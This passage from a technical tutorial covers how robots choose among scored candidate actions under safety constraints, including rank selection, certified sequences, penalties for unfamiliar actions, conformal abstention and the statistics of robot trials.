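Tabbara and colleagues' filter replaces a failing proposal with the nearest action that passes. It searches among 100 noisy copies of the proposal and, in the block-stacking tasks, another 100 actions from a policy trained to maximise safety. If none passes, the robot executes that policy's average action.

One alternative is to execute the safety policy directly whenever a proposal fails. This resembles top-score selection, since the safety policy aims for the highest score. In tests across eight settings, it kept to the safety constraint better than the nearest-action rule in five, worse in two and equally well in one. However, the nearest-action rule completed at least as many tasks in six of the eight. In one block-stacking task with camera input, the nearest-action rule succeeded in 52 per cent of runs, compared with 33 per cent for the safety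 policy.

Aiming for the highest safety score thus tended to improve safety but reduce task success here, whereas with the almonds, rank 1 did worse than rank 10 on both measures. Tabbara and colleagues ran only 50 scenes per setting, so some differences are small.

The nearest passing action often barely passes, so small errors near the threshold matter a lot. In the task of moving a block past obstacles, with exact object positions, the filter reduced collisions from 76 to 46 per cent of runs, which is still far from safe. Task success fell from 100 to 60 per cent, and the arm often jittered in front of an obstacle without getting past it. Searching 200 candidates also took about 220 milliseconds per step, more than four times what the control rate allowed.

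#### Checking safety before ranking

Moroncelli and Roveda (2026), in *Certify, Then Select*, separate the safety check from the ranking. Their method, CAST, works as follows.

1. The robot draws a few short action sequences from the policy, usually eight.
2. It predicts where each sequence would take it, including a braking manoeuvre at the end.
3. It certifies the sequences that stay clear of the hazard by a margin large enough to cover prediction errors.
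4. Among these, it executes the one with the highest estimated chance of completing the task.
5. If none qualifies, it falls back on a corrected action or a backup manoeuvre.

As long as prediction errors stay within the margin, every certified sequence is safe, however wrong the task score is. An overrated action can therefore waste time but can't cause a collision. The almond filter relies on one learned score alone, so a large error in that score can lead directly to a spill.

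In a simulated can-moving task, under five constraints that the policy had never encountered, CAST finished without a violation in 70 to 89 per cent of runs. A conventional filter, which edits the policy's action to make it safe, did so in 37 to 61 per cent. Executing the first certified sequence without ranking did about as well as the conventional filter, so most of the gain came from choosing the top-scored sequence.

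The order of checking and ranking mattered when an action needed a large change to be safe. Moroncelli and Roveda compared CAST with a filter that picked the top-scored sequence and then edited it. The two performed about equally well with obstacles. Under a tight limit on the arm's effort, CAST succeeded in 53 per cent of runs and the other filter in 16 per cent. With milder effort limits on a different task, the other filter did slightly better.

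Ranking certified sequences can still favour the scorer's errors. Success in the can task fell from 89 per cent with four samples to 77 per cent with 32, and success in a simulated driving task with 1,024 samples was 14 per cent. Choosing a lower-ranked certified sequence might help with such large pools, but Moroncelli and Roveda do not test this.

A certified action can also lead to a dead end, where the policy no longer proposes anything that passes. An extended version of CAST simulates what the policy would do next and favours action sequences after which the policy would keep proposing certified ones. In the driving task, where an obstacle blocked one of two routes, this raised the success rate from 81 to 99 per cent.

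All these tests were simulated. The guarantee also holds only for hazards that the robot can describe and predict. A robot can measure its distance from an obstacle, but predicting whether almonds will slide out of a tilted bowl is much harder. A threshold on EigenSafe's learned score would not have this guarantee.

### Penalising unfamiliar actions

If the top-scored action is risky because it is unfamiliar, one can lower its score instead of skipping it. Yu and colleagues do this for language models, with the corrected score

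$$v_{\text{corrected}} = v - \lambda\,\alpha,$$

where $\alpha$ measures how unfamiliar a candidate is and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. To measure $\alpha$, they train a small network to reproduce the scorer's internal features on typical responses. The network makes larger errors on responses unlike those it trained on, and $\alpha$ is the squared error. The candidate with the highest corrected score wins.

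On grade-school maths problems with 512 candidates, the top choice was right 71.5 per cent of the time without the correction and 81.1 per cent with it. Accuracy changed little with the strength of the penalty. It was 80.2 per cent when the penalty had 60 per cent of the weight and the score had 40, and 81.0 per cent when the penalty had 80 per cent of the weight.

For the almond filter, a similar network could learn from the recorded states and actions. The filter would then lower the score of a twist that no demonstrator tried, but could still choose a familiar lift if it scored highest. A fixed rank discards the top-scored action whether or not it is familiar.

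The penalty for unfamiliarity can also fail. A small network worked better than a large one, because the large one could reproduce even unfamiliar features and so failed to flag them. On a harder set of problems, where the scorer was very unreliable, choosing by the corrected score was right only 11.0 per cent of the time, while choosing by familiarity alone was right 22.1 per cent of the time. Correcting for unfamiliarity does not fix a score that is wrong about familiar candidates. The penalty also lowers the score of every unfamiliar action, including any that may be better than those in the demonstrations.

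#### Disagreement between scorers

Bakshi and Bose used five scorers and hard selection to test a penalty for disagreement between scorers, like the one in the MolmoAct2 experiment. On the drawer task with 500 synthetic labels, subtracting one standard deviation of the scores raised the return from 504 to 801, and the drawer opened in all ten runs. With human labels, the drawer opened in only one of ten runs, and on the plate task the return was slightly lower with the penalty.

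The five scorers had learned from the same labels and shared many mistakes, so their disagreement understated the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8. This may also be why a penalty based on disagreement did not prevent the collapse on MolmoAct2. A fixed rank doesn't depend on disagreement between scorers, but it also stays the same when they disagree.

#### Treating unfamiliar states as failures

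A penalty on the current action does not account for where the action leads. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) builds unfamiliarity into the long-run safety score. The robot has a world model, a network that predicts how the scene will change after each action. Several smaller networks make the same prediction, and strong disagreement between them indicates that the robot's data doesn't cover the predicted situation.

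The filter treats such a step as a failure, just like a spill. Let $\ell$ be the margin from known failures, negative once a failure has occurred, and $h$ the uncertainty. The new margin is

$$\tilde{\ell} = \min\{\ell,\ \kappa(\epsilon-h)\},$$

which is also negative whenever $h$ exceeds the threshold $\epsilon$. The positive constant $\kappa$ puts the two on a similar scale. When training computes the long-run safety score from this margin, an action scores badly if it leads towards unfamiliar territory, even if the action itself is ordinary.

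Seo and colleagues assign a score of 0 after an unfamiliar step, which addresses the slow drift that a fixed rank may fail to prevent. They can train on unfamiliar steps because their world model generates them. EigenSafe's training rule could also assign a score of 0 after such a step, but its loss uses only recorded steps, which are familiar by definition.

Conformal prediction sets the threshold $\epsilon$, using held-out data to choose a value with a known error rate. The filter is guaranteed to classify most familiar steps as familiar. The guarantee does not cover how many dangerous unfamiliar steps the filter will catch, because the calibration data contain none. The approach also needs a world model and a newly trained safety score, whereas changing k takes no training.

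#### Reweighting safety and progress

When a score combines safety with progress, an engineer can also change their weights. Khattar and colleagues used saved decisions to fit new weights for each kind of scoring error. On the hardest human-safety tasks, when the arm was too strong, softmax selection completed 43 of 50 runs safely with the fitted weights, compared with 34 with equal weights. But when the arm was too weak, the fitted weights reduced safe completion from 54.2 to 48.8 per cent across the held-out tasks. Fitting can also remove the safety term that a safety filter needs. For position errors, it set the safety weight to zero, which slightly increased both safe completion and violations.

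### Matching the strength of selection to the scorer

Bakshi and Bose let the measured quality of the scores decide how strongly to favour high ones. Their rule gives each candidate the weight

$$w_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{v_i-\tau}{\lambda}\right),$$

so a candidate below the cutoff $\tau$ gets no weight, and one above it gets more the further it exceeds the cutoff. The weights average 1. A smaller $\lambda$ raises the cutoff and concentrates the weight on fewer candidates.

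This is called a χ² rule because it limits the squared differences between the weights and equal weights. Scoring errors with standard deviation $\sigma_e$ can reduce the predicted gain by at most $\sigma_e s$, where $s$ is the root-mean-square size of $w-1$. Bakshi and Bose prove that the worst-case gain is largest when $\lambda$ is chosen so that $\lambda s = \sigma_e$. If the errors vary as much as the scores, no weighting can guarantee a gain, and the rule weights all candidates equally.

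To estimate $\sigma_e$, someone ranks 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. If the scorer orders a share $a$ of them the same way, the estimated correlation between scores and true quality is

$$\hat\rho = \sin\!\big(\pi(a-\tfrac12)\big), \qquad \sigma_e \approx \sigma_v\sqrt{1-\hat\rho^2},$$

where $\sigma_v$ is the standard deviation of the scores. If the scorer gets 50 of the 100 pairs right, $\hat\rho$ is 0 and the rule ignores the scores. With 75 right and bell-curve scores, it keeps about the top two-thirds of the pool, and the top candidate of 50 gets about 9 per cent of the weight. With 90 right, it keeps about the top fifth and gives the top candidate roughly a quarter of the weight. An engineer with a fixed k would have to find the right strength by running the robot.

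In simulation, with pairs ranked by true return, the calibrated rule kept 94 per cent of the cloned policy's return on the drawer task and 86 per cent on the plate task, and succeeded in every run. Hard selection with the same five scorers succeeded in eight of ten runs on the drawer task and six of ten on the plate task. But averaging all the proposals equally, without using the scores, gave a slightly higher return than the calibrated rule on both tasks. On these tasks, the rule prevented most of the damage from a poor scorer but gained nothing from the scores. It improved on the cloned policy in the hopping-robot task, but in the window task it was too conservative to gain as much as harder selection.

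The ranking has to come from someone whose mistakes differ from the scorer's. When the researcher who had labelled the scorer's training data also ranked the pairs, the rule relied too heavily on the scorer and the drawer opened in 5 of 10 runs. It opened in all 10 with the other researcher's rankings. Both researchers called about 70 per cent of the pairs ties, and correcting for these ties also brought the first researcher's result to 10 of 10.

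The planner averages its plans, but averaging would be risky for the almond arm when the candidates include both left-rim and right-rim grasps. The almond filter would have to draw one candidate at random according to the weights, and the bound still covers this on average. In Bakshi and Bose's drawer task, drawing a single plan did worse than averaging.

### Refusing to act

All these ways of choosing fail if every candidate is unsafe. If only 1 per cent of the policy's proposals are safe in some state, 61 per cent of fifty-candidate pools contain no safe action. Algorithm 1 still executes the tenth-ranked candidate from such a pool. To avoid this, the robot needs a rule for rejecting the whole pool and a safe action to take instead.

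Refusing when no candidate passes a threshold becomes less effective as the pool grows. In Khattar and colleagues' saved decisions with position errors, there were 268 cases where none of the first 5 candidates looked safe. That number fell to 68 with 10 candidates, 3 with 30 and 0 with 50.

Combining a threshold with a rank could help. The robot would refuse to act unless the third-ranked candidate passed the threshold. Suppose all 50 candidates in a pool are unsafe, but each has a 1 per cent chance of passing by mistake. At least one passes 39 per cent of the time, but three or more pass, and the robot wrongly goes ahead, only about 1.4 per cent of the time. These figures assume that the scorer's mistakes are independent, and a shared mistake could let many unsafe candidates through together. The robot will also sometimes refuse a pool with one or two good actions. If 10 per cent of the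 proposals are safe and the scores are accurate, it refuses about 11 per cent of pools, nearly all of which contain a safe action.

#### Conformal abstention

Conformal abstention sets the threshold for refusing from recorded outcomes. It needs a predictor of whether the action that the filter selects will cause a violation, and a set of $m$ calibration cases whose outcomes are known. The robot refuses when the predicted risk is above a threshold. The engineer chooses the loosest threshold for which

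$$\frac{\text{violations let through}+1}{m+1}\le\varepsilon.$$

With 199 calibration cases and a target $\varepsilon$ of 5 per cent, the threshold may let through at most nine violations. With fewer than 19 cases, the 5 per cent target can't be guaranteed even if the threshold lets through none.

If new cases come from the same conditions as the calibration cases, the chance of executing a violation in a new case is at most $\varepsilon$. This bound holds even if the scores have errors of any size or shape, and a fixed rank has no comparable guarantee.

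The guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets and new cases, so the violation rate can exceed 5 per cent on a hard task while staying below it on easy ones. Setting a separate threshold for each task helps, but each task then needs its own calibration data. The 5 per cent is also a share of all cases, including those the robot refuses, so if it refuses half of them, up to 10 per cent of the actions it executes could cause violations. If the filter steers the arm into states unlike the calibration cases, the guarantee no longer applies.

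A poor predictor doesn't break the guarantee, but it makes the robot refuse far more often. If 30 per cent of selected actions cause violations and the predictor does no better than chance at identifying them, the robot has to refuse about five cases in six to meet the 5 per cent target. The spread of the fifty candidates is an unreliable measure of risk because it also depends on how much randomness goes into sampling them. The candidates can vary widely when all are safe, or be nearly identical when the lift will cause a spill.

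The robot's action after a refusal matters as much as the refusal. Moroncelli and Roveda found that, in one of their manipulation tasks, every run with a violation had used a fallback action that failed the safety check. In a test with a crossing pedestrian, they replaced such fallbacks with the braking manoeuvre that CAST had already checked, and recalibrated the forecast of the pedestrian's path. Success rose from 60 to 81 per cent. The number of contacts did not fall, but all of them now happened after the robot had stopped. An arm handling almonds may still spill them if it stops with a badly gripped bowl in the air, so it would need a safety-checked way to put the bowl down.

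## Setting and testing a rank on a new system

Jang and colleagues found their rank by trying five values on the arm, so k ≈ n/5 is only a starting point for another robot. An engineer can narrow the choice before running many hardware trials. Published experiments support parts of the procedure below, and the rest is arithmetic or untested reasoning.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose the pool size and sampling temperature | Published experiments; the figures for small pools are arithmetic |
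| 2. Check the ranking on the policy's own candidates | Published experiments; comparing regret rank by rank is untested |
| 3. Estimate how often high-ranked candidates are overrated, and pick a starting rank | Arithmetic and untested reasoning |
| 4. Compare several ranks on the robot | The almond experiment and standard statistics |
| 5. Confirm the choice, and retest after changes | Standard statistics and published cases where a new policy changed the result |

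### Step 1: Set up the pool

The candidates must differ enough for filtering to matter. *Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers* (2026) notes that policies trained on a single task can become almost deterministic, so that fifty sampled actions are nearly identical. Its single-task experiments use policies whose training stopped early, which keeps their actions varied but may make them perform worse.

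In a flow-matching policy, an engineer can also raise the sampling temperature T, which multiplies the random noise that each action starts from. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *RLDX-1 Technical Report*, tried this on a humanoid robot that twists a light bulb in its socket until it lights. In recorded situations, the best of ten candidates scored clearly above the average only at temperatures above 2. The real robot was unsafe to run at such temperatures because it occasionally made out-of-distribution movements, so they chose T = 1.5 as a compromise.

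They then sampled eight candidates at T = 1.5 and executed the top-scored one. This reduced the average number of twists from 8.5 to 4.9 for a policy with one round of reinforcement learning, but policies with two and three rounds needed 2.3 and 2.2 more twists with the filter than without it. With 32 candidates, the first policy needed 5.7 twists, more than with eight.

Kim and colleagues conclude that sampling helps a policy that is still learning but leads a well-trained one away from its best actions. However, they do not report results for choosing at random at T = 1.5, so the extra noise alone may have caused the harm. They also built the scorer on features from the first policy, which may be why it worked best with that policy.

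It therefore makes sense to start at T = 1 and raise it only if the candidates are nearly identical. Even then, more spread may not produce better options. In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) sampled 32 actions at each of 48 moments in simulated household tasks and picked widely spread sets of four or eight. These sets were no more likely to contain a successful action than the first four or eight samples.

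A filter can avoid the extreme top even with a small pool. With n = 8 and k = 2, it executes an action from the policy's top 1 per cent in about 0.3 per cent of steps, compared with 1 per cent for the unfiltered policy. A larger pool offers a finer choice of ranks and less variation around the chosen percentile, so n should be as large as the control rate comfortably allows.

### Step 2: Check the ranking on the policy's own candidates

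A scorer that does well on held-out recordings can still rank the policy's proposals badly, so the test needs pools from the policy itself. Kendall's τ measures how well the scorer orders a whole pool:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the right order} - \text{pairs in the wrong order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

It is 1 for a perfect ranking, about 0 for a random one and −1 for a reversed one. (A common variant, $\tau_b$, also adjusts for ties.) Normalized regret measures only the quality of the chosen candidate:

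$$\text{normalized regret} = \frac{q_{\text{best}} - q_{\text{chosen}}}{q_{\text{best}} - q_{\text{mean}}}.$$

Here $q$ is a candidate's true quality. The regret is 0 if the filter picks the best candidate, 1 if its pick equals the pool's average, and above 1 if its pick is worse than average.

Singh (2026), in *Goal Retrieval versus Action-Value Ordering*, applied both measures to pools of 64 actions in a simulated maze. Two of the scorers were contrastive, meaning they were trained to distinguish the goals a recorded action led towards from unrelated goals. They scored the right goal higher in about 96 per cent of comparisons, but were much worse at ranking actions.

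| Scorer | Kendall's τ | Normalized regret of the top choice |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to estimate an action's value | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Contrastive | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| Contrastive, with scores limited to a fixed range | 0.23 | 1.15 |

The scorer in the last row ordered about six pairs in ten correctly, yet its top choice was worse than an average candidate. This suggests that its errors were concentrated near the top, where a fixed rank could help. Singh does not report the regret of lower-ranked choices, but an engineer could calculate it for every k from the same kind of data.

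Estimating the true quality of each candidate is harder. Singh averaged three separately trained value networks and kept only the cases where the candidates differed by clearly more than the networks disagreed. That left 688 of 1,500 cases in this maze, and two other mazes failed the reliability check. The value-trained scorer also resembles these networks, which probably makes its result look better than it should.

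A simulator allows a more direct test:

1. Save the simulator's state partway through a run, and draw and score one pool of candidates.
2. Execute the top-ranked candidate, then let the unfiltered policy finish the run.
3. Restore the saved state and do the same for other ranks, such as 2, 5, 10 and 25.
4. Record violations and task completion separately for each rank.
5. Repeat from many saved states.

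All the ranks should come from the same pool, as *DiVeR* uses one pool to compare selection rules. Reusing the same random noise for the policy's later actions, as Singh did, removes another source of chance differences.

This test needs many saved states because the choice of action often makes no difference. Yuan and colleagues executed 16 candidates from each of their 48 states. In 42 of those states, the candidates all led to success or all led to failure. If that is typical, 200 saved states would include only about 25 where the choice of rank could change the outcome.

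The effect of a single action may also be too small to detect. Singh found no clear difference in executed return between the scorers with τ of 0.90 and 0.41. Applying each rank for a second or so before returning to the unfiltered policy should make differences easier to see.

If safety keeps improving up to rank 1, there is no reason to skip the top-scored action. If no rank beats a random candidate, the scorer needs better training data. Bakshi and Bose collected such data by using half of their 500 labels on runs of the planner itself. With hard selection and the same total number of labels, the return on their drawer task rose from 504 to 834.

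### Step 3: Choose a starting rank

The runs from saved states also indicate how often the scorer rates a dangerous action highly. Suppose a share $p$ of the policy's proposals is overrated and always outranks the rest, as in the earlier illustration. Setting k/n equal to $p$ is not enough, because some pools contain more overrated candidates than average. With $p$ = 10 per cent and n = 50, the candidate at rank 5 is overrated in 57 per cent of steps. The share falls to 2.5 per cent at rank 10 and 0.1 per cent at rank 13.

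A k/n of at least twice $p$ is a reasonable starting point for a pool of fifty. Smaller pools need a higher ratio, since with n = 10 the candidate at rank 2 would still be overrated in 26 per cent of steps.

Overrated candidates may cluster in a few states, so an engineer should count them in each state instead of relying on the average share. If the rank needed to avoid them is near the middle of the pool, a threshold or a rule for refusing to act may work better.

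If no simulator can reproduce the task, the engineer can use EigenSafe's training rule as an easier check on the real robot. An executed action's score times $\gamma$ should on average equal the mean score of the next pool, counting a failure as 0. If $\gamma$ is 0.98 and the actions executed with k = 1 score 0.90 on average, the next pools should average about 0.88. If they average only 0.70, the scorer overrates its top choices by about a quarter. The engineer can then repeat the check with k = 10 and see whether the gap closes.

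This check can reveal a problem before anything spills, but it misses errors that persist from one step to the next. If the scorer overrates a whole region of states, the next pool's scores will also be too high. Jang and colleagues do not report using such a check.

### Step 4: Compare ranks on the robot

The trials should include the starting rank and three other conditions:

- With k = 1, the engineer can see whether skipping the top-scored action helps at all.
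- The median rank, k = 25 in a pool of 50, avoids both extremes without favouring high scores. If it does as well as the starting rank, the gain may come from avoiding unusual actions rather than from choosing safer ones.
- A random choice from the pool stands in for the unfiltered policy, and it has the same computing delay as the filter if the robot still scores every candidate.

If the engineer raised the temperature in step 1, the policy also needs a test at T = 1. Without it, the engineer can't tell whether the filter is only repairing damage from the extra noise.

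Testers should record task completion and safety violations separately, because one can get worse without the other. When Khattar and colleagues raised the number of candidates from 5 to 75 in a simulated soda-handover task, completion fell from 50 to 10 per cent with no violations. In a banana-placing task, going from 5 to 50 candidates raised the share of runs with a violation from 40 to 80 per cent, although the robot completed the task every time. These figures are rough because they come from ten runs per setting.

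#### How many trials

Suppose one rank succeeds in 70 per cent of runs and another in 90 per cent. The number of trials $m$ that each rank needs is approximately

$$m = \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar r(1-\bar r)} + 0.84\sqrt{r_1(1-r_1)+r_2(1-r_2)}\Big)^2}{(r_1-r_2)^2},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two success rates and $\bar r$ is their average. The 1.96 sets a 5 per cent risk of declaring a difference between equally good ranks (a two-sided test), and the 0.84 sets an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. With rates of 0.7 and 0.9, this gives

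$$m = \frac{(1.109+0.461)^2}{0.04} \approx 62.$$

With 20 trials per rank, as in the almond experiment, the same test would detect this difference only about a third of the time. Smaller differences need far more trials. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives about 356 trials per policy for distinguishing rates of 60 and 70 per cent, which agrees with the formula.

Testing five conditions with 62 trials each takes 310 runs. Matching the trials, for example by giving two ranks the same bowl position and the same amount of almonds, can reduce this number. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) gives 57 matched pairs as the requirement for detecting a twenty-point difference. The requirement depends on how often the two ranks produce different outcomes. By the usual formula for paired results, 57 pairs are enough if the outcomes differ in 30 per cent of them, and about 41 are enough if they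 differ in 22 per cent.

Graded results help more. The same survey describes a gap that took 80 pass-or-fail trials to establish but only 18 trials with a continuous score. For the almond arm, the score could be the weight of almonds that lands in the pan, with the spilled weight recorded separately.

An engineer can also stop early if the difference is obvious, but this requires a sequential test, which is designed for repeated checking. Checking an ordinary test after every run and stopping at the first significant result produces too many false alarms. The sequential test in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) adapts the number of trials to the difficulty of the comparison, and *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends sequential testing to graded results.

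All these calculations assume independent trials. *Physical AI* warns that a shared set-up or operator can make trials correlated, so the engineer should switch between ranks in random order instead of finishing all the trials at one rank before starting the next.

### Step 5: Confirm the choice and retest after changes

When several ranks are tested, the best result is usually partly luck. If four ranks all have a true success rate of 70 per cent and each gets 20 trials, the highest observed rate will average about 80 per cent. A fresh set of trials at the chosen rank gives an estimate without this bias.

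If the pool size changes later, the rank needs to change too. For example, if an engineer keeps k = 10 but reduces n from 50 to 20 to save computing time, the average percentile of the chosen action falls from the 80th to the 52nd, and the filter barely favours safer actions.

With k = 4 and n = 20, the average is back at 81 per cent, but the smaller pool gives less protection. If 4 per cent of proposals are overrated, as in the illustration, the filter would execute an overrated action in about 0.7 per cent of steps, far more often than with rank 10 of 50.

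A new policy needs new tests even if it is better than the old one, as the light-bulb results show. The scorer also has to suit the policy. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) cites a case where pairing the RoboMonkey scorer with π0 cut simulated success on deliberately difficult instructions to under a fifth. The engineer should therefore repeat the procedure from step 2 after changing the policy, scorer or temperature.

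### Signs of trouble

Some problems appear only after the filter has been running for a while. The table lists likely causes, not certain ones.

| Sign | What it suggests | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted safety rises but outcomes do not improve | The scorer overrates the actions that the filter favours | A larger k, or labels from filtered runs |
| Runs are safe but the arm stays idle | Pauses score well, or the arm has reached a place that the scorer overrates | A larger k, or a separate check for progress |
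| The arm switches jerkily between movements | Different ways of doing the task take turns at rank k | Longer action sequences, or a preference for continuing the last movement |
| Scores are low across the whole pool | The arm is in a state where every candidate is risky | A threshold with a safe way to stop, and demonstrations of recovery from such states |

A rise in predicted safety is a warning sign only when actual outcomes don't improve with it. When Khattar and colleagues raised the number of candidates from 5 to 75 in a frying-pan task, the predicted reward of the chosen actions rose from 0.119 to 0.196, but their actual reward fell from just above zero to just below it. The robot almost never completed the task, whereas with a perfect scorer it completed the task in every run.

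But a scorer can also fail without this sign. On the drawer task with synthetic labels, Bakshi and Bose found that harder selection raised the predicted return of the executed runs while the true return fell. With human labels, both returns fell. They suggest that the planner was choosing plans that looked good at one moment and not at the next.

Idleness does not always mean caution either. When the drawer arm moved outside its training data, it stopped in a spot that the scorer rated highly. Before concluding that an idle arm is too cautious, the engineer should check whether it has stopped somewhere its training data covers.

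Low scores are easier to judge when compared with the pool's usual scores at the same stage of the task. If the whole pool scores far below normal during a lift, changing k will probably not help much.

### A worked choice between two ranks

Suppose an engineer has narrowed the choice to ranks 5 and 10 for a pool of 50 actions, and runs 100 fresh trials of each in random order. The counts below are invented.

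| Rank | Poured safely | Safe but unfinished | Spill or collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 5 | 80 | 6 | 14 |
| k = 10 | 73 | 23 | 4 |

Rank 5 has the higher success rate, but the difference is weak evidence that it is the better rank. By Fisher's exact test, two ranks with the same true success rate would differ by at least this much about a third of the time. The difference in violations, 14 to 4, is harder to attribute to chance, because a gap at least that large would occur in only about 2 per cent of experiments if the true violation rates were equal.

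The choice then depends on how much worse a violation is than an unfinished run. If an unfinished run costs 1 and a violation costs $c$, the total costs are

$$6 + 14c \;\text{ for } k = 5, \qquad 23 + 4c \;\text{ for } k = 10.$$

They are equal at $c$ = 1.7. An engineer who would accept two unfinished pours to prevent one spill or collision should choose rank 10. If an unfinished run only needs a restart, while a spill means cleaning the stove and refilling the bowl, $c$ is probably well above 1.7.

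Rank 10 might still be too dangerous for the job. With 4 violations in 100 trials, the 95 per cent Wilson interval for its true violation rate runs from about 1.6 to 9.8 per cent. If the kitchen's limit is 5 per cent, these trials do not establish that rank 10 meets it, and the engineer would need to run more trials before using the arm there.
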